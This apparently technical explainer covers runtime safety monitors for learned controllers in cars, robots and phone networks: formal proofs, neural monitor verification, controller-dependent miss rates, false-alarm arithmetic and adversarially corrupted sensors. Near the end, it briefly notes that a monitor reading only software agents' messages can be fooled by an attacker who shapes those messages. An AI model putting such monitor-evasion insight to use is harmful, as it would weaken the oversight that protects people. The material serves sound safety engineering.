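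Prebet and colleagues found that the written description of their highway task did not match the simulator setup they had been given. According to the description, the "brake" command always slows a moving car, but in the simulator it lowered a target speed by one step. A car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 would respond to "brake" by accelerating to the new target of 15. A proof based on the description was correct but did not apply to the simulator, so the researchers trained new networks with commands that matched the description.

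### A proved monitor for work beside robots

Rashid (2026), in *LeanSafeHRC*, removes the separate translation step that Copilot needs. The monitor is for robots that share a workspace with people. Rashid wrote it in Lean 4, which is both a programming language and a proof checker, so the proofs are about the same definitions that run. (Lean's own compiler still has to translate them correctly.)

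The monitor receives the distance between the person and the robot, the robot's speed, the contact force and an emergency signal. It compares them with thresholds and assigns one of four risk levels, each of which has a matching action:

| Risk level | Example | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No person present | Continue |
| Warning | Person fairly close, or robot too fast | Reduce speed |
| Danger | Person very close, or too much force | Protective stop |
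| Emergency | Emergency signal | Emergency stop |

Rashid proves that the monitor always chooses an action that its policy permits for the current risk level. The monitor lets the robot continue unrestricted only if the level is "safe", and it never chooses a stricter action than the policy requires. Lean also checked the results for seven example situations, which together cover all four levels.

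These general theorems connect the action to the calculated risk level, not to the actual danger. They would still hold if the monitor classified every situation as safe. The seven examples rule out that mistake, but they don't show that the thresholds are right. The monitor takes the thresholds and the sensor readings as given, and Rashid leaves each robot's engineers to validate the thresholds.

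A fixed distance threshold can easily be too short. Suppose a person walks towards a robot arm at 1.6 m/s while the arm moves towards them at 1 m/s and needs half a second to stop. The person covers 80 cm in that time and the arm another 25 cm, so the protective stop must begin while they are at least 1.05 m apart. With a threshold of 50 cm, the monitor would satisfy every theorem and the arm would still hit the person. ModelPlex avoids this mistake by deriving the threshold from a model of the motion. LeanSafeHRC has no such model, and Rashid has not yet connected the monitor to a physical robot or live sensors.

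### When the monitor is a neural network

All the monitors proved correct so far are short programs with rules that people can read. A learned monitor may instead be a neural network with millions of fitted parameters. Engineers can try to verify the network, measure its errors statistically, or put a checker around it that can be proved correct.

Verification is possible for a very small network. Suppose engineers want a monitor for the stop-sign car that raises an alarm whenever the distance d is less than v², the distance the car needs to stop. Training produces a network with a single neuron, and it raises an alarm when

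d < v + 2 × max(0, v − 1).

To prove that this monitor never misses at speeds from 0 to 2, engineers have to show that the right-hand side is never less than v². The neuron is inactive at speeds up to 1, so the right-hand side is v, which is at least v² in that range. At speeds from 1 to 2, the right-hand side is 3v − 2. Subtracting v² leaves (v − 1)(2 − v), which is never negative in that range, so the monitor has no misses. It does raise some false alarms. At a speed of 1.5, for example, it requires 2.5 units of road when 2.25 would be enough. The proof doesn't cover speeds above 2, and at 2.5 the monitor requires only 5.5 units although the car needs 6.25.

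One neuron of this type creates two cases, and n neurons can create up to 2ⁿ. The barrier network with eight layers of 16 neurons could therefore have up to 2¹²⁸ cases, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Henzinger and colleagues got no answer for this network from a conventional verifier within two hours. Verifiers rule out many cases at once, but they can still fail to reach an answer for larger networks.

Prebet and colleagues note that standard network verifiers also don't support the conditions that ModelPlex derives for realistic systems, which combine many alternatives and contain terms such as v². They used their own tool, NCubeV, which can handle both. Their first attempt to verify a neural highway controller took 3.6 hours and didn't prove the controller safe, but found 538 cases that led to a crash in the simulator's default environment. The controller received a short list of positions and speeds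 and chose between braking, accelerating and doing neither. A neural monitor with the same inputs would be similarly hard to verify.

Engineers usually have no mathematical condition to prove for a monitor that reads camera images, just as they have no mathematical definition of a pedestrian. Statistical guarantees, such as the taxiing detector's limit on missed unsafe images, don't need such a condition, but they hold only in situations like those in the calibration set.

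The remaining option is to leave the neural network unverified and let it raise extra alarms, but not cancel those of a checker that has been proved correct. The checker's guarantee then holds however badly the network performs, as long as the response to an extra alarm is itself safe. The network can still catch dangers that the checker's rules don't cover, but its false alarms add to the checker's.

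Prebet and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for controllers, called a shield. Suppose a network assigns 60% to accelerating, 30% to holding its speed and 10% to braking, and the proved check rejects acceleration. A monitor with a fixed fallback would brake, whereas a shield selects the permitted action that the network rated highest, so the car holds its speed. This avoids unnecessary braking without weakening the proof.

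A checker around the taxiing detector would need a reliable measurement of the aircraft's position that doesn't come from the camera. With satellite positioning, engineers could derive a check on the distance from the centreline and prove it correct for a model of the aircraft's motion. The proof would depend on the satellite receiver's accuracy instead of the neural network's. Without such a measurement, the detector has only its statistical guarantee.

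## What an imperfect monitor guarantees

Multiplying the rate of dangerous controller errors by the share of them that the monitor misses seems to give the crash rate. Estimating these two numbers takes far less testing than measuring the crash rate directly. To show with 95% confidence that a car crashes at most once in 100 million km, engineers need about 300 million km of driving without a crash. If they split the target into one dangerous error per 10,000 km and one miss per 10,000 errors, they need only about 30,000 km without an error and 30,000 staged hazards without a miss.

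*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) calls this solution "illusory" because the share of errors a monitor catches depends on the controller it watches. The paper uses a simulated car to demonstrate the problem.

### A safer controller in a less safe car

The controller was a single neural network that drove the car through a simulated city. The researchers saved it at five stages of training, C1 to C5. The monitor was a program with no learned parts. It tracked objects with LiDAR, which the controller didn't use, and braked when the car came too close to an object for their relative speed.

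Each version of the controller drove 2,400 trips, which combined 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random seeds. The test of the monitor worked as follows:

1. The controller drove without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination, while the simulator recorded its commands.
2. The simulator replayed the trip with the monitor running but unable to brake. Alerts that came earlier than necessary counted as false alarms.
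3. In the last two seconds before the crash, the monitor could brake. If the car avoided the crash, the monitor had caught the error.

The replay was necessary because an early false alarm could have slowed the car so that it never met the hazard. These are the results for C2 and C5, the two best controllers:

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor, C2 / C5 | Crashes the monitor prevented, C2 / C5 | Crashes per km with monitor, C2 / C5 |
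|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 / 0.29 | 76% / 57% | 0.120 / 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 / 0.32 | 73% / 54% | 0.130 / 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 / 0.51 | 75% / 60% | 0.173 / 0.204 |
| Twice as many of both | 0.74 / 0.55 | 74% / 60% | 0.192 / 0.220 |

At every level of traffic, the extra training reduced crashes when the controller drove alone but increased them when it drove with the monitor. With twice the vehicles, C5 alone crashed 26% less often than C2 alone, but C5 with the monitor crashed 18% more often than C2 with the monitor. Engineers who measured the monitor with C2 and assumed it would work equally well with C5 would have underestimated the average crash rate by 39%.

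The paper gives no margins of error, and in normal traffic the complete car's crash rate rose by only 4%, which could be chance. The monitor's decline is clearer, since the share of crashes it prevented fell by 14 to 19 percentage points at every level. The car was also far from roadworthy, as even C5 crashed about every 3.4 km in normal traffic without the monitor. Terrosi and colleagues therefore present the result as proof that the effect can occur, not as evidence of how common it is.

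In this test, the monitor could prevent crashes but not cause them, whereas on a real road, sudden braking could cause a rear-end collision. With C5 in normal traffic, the monitor raised a false alarm in 0.6% of time steps. At ten steps per second, that is one every 17 seconds on average, though false alarms probably came in clusters.

### Fewer errors and more crashes

For example, suppose a controller makes 100 dangerous errors and the monitor catches 90, leaving 10 crashes. After more training, the controller makes only 20 errors, but the monitor catches just 5, leaving 15 crashes.

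The monitor need not have changed. Perhaps in 90 of the original errors the controller braked late behind another car, which the monitor can always correct. In the other 10, the controller turned across the path of a motorcycle, which the monitor always detects too late. Training removes 85 of the late-braking errors but also teaches the controller to turn more boldly, which adds 5 errors that the monitor can't correct.

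If training had removed the same 85 errors without adding any, the monitor would have caught 5 of the remaining 15. Its success rate would have fallen from 90% to 33%, but the car would still have crashed 10 times. A falling success rate alone therefore doesn't mean the car has become more dangerous. In the simulated car, however, crashes that the monitor failed to prevent happened more often per kilometre, so the extra training must have added crashes of this kind as well as removing many that the monitor could prevent.

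### When failure rates can be multiplied

The correct calculation is

P(crash) = P(controller error) × P(miss, given that error).

The second factor must describe the errors this controller makes. Engineers can replace it with a separately measured miss rate only if the monitor's failures are independent of the controller's.

Suppose low sun affects 1% of road scenes. In those scenes, the controller and the monitor each fail half the time, and in all other scenes each fails 0.5% of the time, so each has an overall failure rate of about 1%. Low sun alone makes both fail in 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25% of all scenes, or one in 400. If their failures were independent, both would fail in only about one scene in 10,000. When the controller makes an error, the monitor misses it about 25% of the time, compared with about 1% if failures were independent.

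Using a different sensor for the monitor can reduce this dependence, just as using a different pretrained model can reduce shared blind spots. But a different sensor doesn't guarantee independence. The simulated car's monitor had its own sensor and no learned parts, yet its miss rate changed with the controller's training.

### Rare dangers and repeated alarms

When danger is rare, most alarms can be false even if the monitor is accurate. Suppose one camera frame in 10,000 is dangerous, and the monitor flags 99% of dangerous frames and 1% of safe ones. In a million frames, it would flag 99 of the 100 dangerous frames and 9,999 of the 999,900 safe ones, so only about 1 alarm in 100 would be genuine.

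Engineers can make the system respond only after several alarms in a row. The table assumes that one short sequence of frames in 10,000 is dangerous throughout, that the others are safe throughout, and that the monitor's errors in successive frames are independent:

| Alarms required | Dangerous sequences detected | Safe sequences with a false response | Responses that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
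| 1 | 99% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 98% | 0.01% | 50% |
| 3 | 97% | 0.0001% | 99% |

Real results would be worse because false alarms, like the taxiing detector's misses, tend to cluster. If each false alarm has a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame, three in a row occur in 0.81% of safe sequences, and only about 1% of responses are to real danger. To raise that share to half, the system would have to wait for 45 alarms in a row before responding, even if the monitor never missed a dangerous frame.

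Waiting also uses up lead time. At ten frames per second, the third alarm comes 0.2 seconds after the first, and a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 m in that time. The 45th alarm comes after 4.4 seconds and 61 m. The simulated car's monitor gave only two seconds of lead time, or about 28 m at that speed. If the car needs 14 m to brake, it can wait about one second before braking.

A system's safety margin determines how many alarms it can wait for before responding. *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (2023) gives an example with three levels of margin. With the largest margin, the monitor can misjudge the risk for two cycles without the vehicle breaking its safety rule. With the middle margin, it can misjudge the risk for one cycle, and with the smallest it must always be right. Waiting for three alarms delays the response by two cycles,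 so in this example it is acceptable only with the largest margin.

A false-alarm rate should also be given with the time period it covers. The monitor in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026), like the betting monitor for barrier functions, is designed to limit false alarms over all sampling times together, not just at each one.

### Bounding the risk over a mission

Engineers can use a monitor's error rates to bound the risk of a whole mission. Sylvester Kaczmarek's *A neuromorphic safety monitor for verifiable runtime assurance in stochastic control loops* (2026) derives such a bound. According to Al-Eryani's *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), Kaczmarek treats the monitor as a sensor that makes random errors, and uses its measured miss rate, its false-alarm rate and the distribution of its delays to bound the probability of failure over a finite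 period.

A simple bound of this kind, which is an illustration and not Kaczmarek's formula, is

risk ≤ H × [m + (1 − m) × d] + F × c.

H is the expected number of dangerous controller errors during the mission, m is the probability that the monitor misses one, and d is the probability that a correct alarm comes too late. F is the expected number of false alarms, and c is the probability that an unnecessary response causes an accident. The bound holds because the probability of at least one accident is at most the expected number of accidents. The bound also assumes that the fallback always works when the alarm comes in time.

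Suppose that for a ten-hour mission H is 0.02, m is 5%, d is 1%, F is 5 and c is 0.01%. Missed and late alarms add about 0.12% to the bound and false alarms add 0.05%, so the risk is at most 0.17%. If retraining halves the number of dangerous errors but raises m to 40%, the bound rises to 0.46%.

The period has to be finite because H and F grow with time. For a thousand of the original missions, the bound exceeds 100%, so it is useless.

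The delay used in a risk bound must include all the time between the start of the danger and the response. In *Verifiable Control and Calibrated Trust in Embodied Neuromorphic Agents for Safety-Critical Applications*, Kaczmarek reports that the safety logic for a space robot took 0.35 milliseconds at the median and 0.48 milliseconds at the 99th percentile. These figures cover only computation, so the bound must also include the time the sensors need to register the danger and any wait for repeated alarms.

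A system can also achieve a low risk by rejecting almost every input. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) therefore proposes a statistical guarantee that accounts for both how confidently the monitor classifies an input as safe or unsafe and how likely it is to be able to classify the next input confidently. If the monitor can't confidently classify 10% of future inputs, the system needs another safe response for them.

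### When an attacker controls the inputs

Kaczmarek's bound holds only if errors occur at a measurable rate. Al-Eryani argues that deliberate corruption of the monitor's inputs has no such rate, so the guarantee can fail abruptly rather than weaken gradually. The paper's example is a mobile phone network in which a learned controller manages the load on each cell. A monitor hands control to a verified fallback when the load approaches a limit, but many of its measurements come from handsets, which an attacker can own.

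Suppose three sensors measure the distance to an obstacle, and the monitor uses the middle reading. If each sensor independently gives a wrong reading 1% of the time, at least two are wrong at once only about 3 times in 10,000. A small increase in the sensors' error rate raises this risk slightly.

An attacker who controls one of the three sensors can't change the result as long as the other two are correct. With control of two, the attacker can make both report 40 m when the obstacle is 5 m away, and the monitor will be wrong every time. Al-Eryani calls this kind of jump in the attacker's influence a discontinuity.

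A better algorithm can't solve the problem, because the sensors would give the same readings of 40, 40 and 5 m if the obstacle were 40 m away and the attacker had corrupted only the third sensor. Al-Eryani proves the same for the phone network by constructing a safe and an unsafe sequence of events that produce identical measurements.

To withstand q corrupted measurement channels, the monitor must be able to determine the system's state after losing any 2q channels, a condition called 2q-sparse observability. The number is 2q because two explanations of the same readings can each involve up to q corrupted channels, possibly different ones. Both explanations must fit the readings from all the other channels, so if those readings determine the state, the explanations agree on it.

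The monitor doesn't always need the full state, because it only has to determine whether the system is safe. In Al-Eryani's model of six cells with eight measurement channels, the monitor could withstand one corrupted channel if it had to determine the load on every cell. It could withstand two if safety depended on one particular cell, and three if safety depended only on the total load. Trusted measurements help even more. With three counters that handsets could not influence, the monitor could withstand corruption of all six handset channels at once.

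The proof applies to a simplified linear model with an immediate response and no measurement noise. It also assumes the monitor intervenes only after the system leaves the region where the monitor stays quiet. With noise, the condition is still necessary but no longer guarantees safety with certainty.

A more cautious monitor can intervene whenever any state that fits the readings is dangerous. It would brake for readings of 40, 40 and 5 m, which keeps the car safe but lets the attacker stop it at will. Al-Eryani found the same trade-off between availability and safety in the phone network.

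The argument also applies to a monitor that reads only the messages of the software agents it supervises. An attacker may be able to influence every message, so the monitor has no trusted channel and can't withstand even a single corrupted channel. In a test of such a monitor, no agent's trust score fell below 0.48 even though the network left its safe range.

### Moving safety from the model to the monitor

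Companies may rely on monitors because they have no accepted way to show that a learned model is safe. For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people who worked on machine learning for critical systems, mostly in the car and telecommunications industries. They found that existing safety standards often didn't suit machine learning, so companies often used a conventional monitor to ensure safety.

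One developer of sensor and perception systems objected that safety had "moved from the model to the monitor" and said it should come from the combination of the two. An engineer who worked on automated driving said that a second check reduced the true positive rate, so the system lost some of the model's correct detections. The engineer also said the team couldn't inspect a supplier's neural network because the supplier wouldn't disclose the details.

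Ten interviews can't show how common these problems are. But the simulated car supports the developer's objection, because no one can assess a requirement such as "the monitor must prevent 75% of crashes" without specifying the controller. Heyn and colleagues recommend dividing the safety requirements between the model and the monitor. They expect this to allow faster monitors that need less computing power and restrict the model less.

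### What to measure again after an update

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers must reassess the controller and monitor together whenever the learned component changes. The main quantities to measure again are:

- **The accident rate of the complete system.** The tests should let the monitor act throughout each run, so that they include accidents caused by false alarms.
- **The miss rate on the new controller's errors.** Recordings of the old controller can show whether the monitor still catches the old errors, but they don't contain the new ones.
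- **False alarms.** A controller may learn bold manoeuvres that it can complete safely but that make the monitor brake. Alarms also become less credible as the controller improves. If dangerous frames fall from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 in the earlier example, only about 1 alarm in 1,000 is genuine.
- **Lead time.** A controller that drives faster or turns later may leave the fallback less time to act.

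Engineers also have to check whether any statistical calibration still applies. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) gives a limit on misses that loosens by however much the faults in operation differ from those in calibration. The taxiing detector's guarantee weakens in a similar way at a new airport.

The Simplex decision module needs no new safety proof after a controller update if the machine, its sensors and its fallback are unchanged. Engineers still have to measure how often the module intervenes, because it may reject more commands from the new controller.

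Monitors without such a proof get harder to reassess as the controller improves, because dangerous errors become rarer. To estimate a miss rate of about 40% to within 3 percentage points, engineers need roughly 1,000 such errors. If the controller makes one every 10,000 km, collecting them takes 10 million km of driving, in simulation or on the road, after each update.
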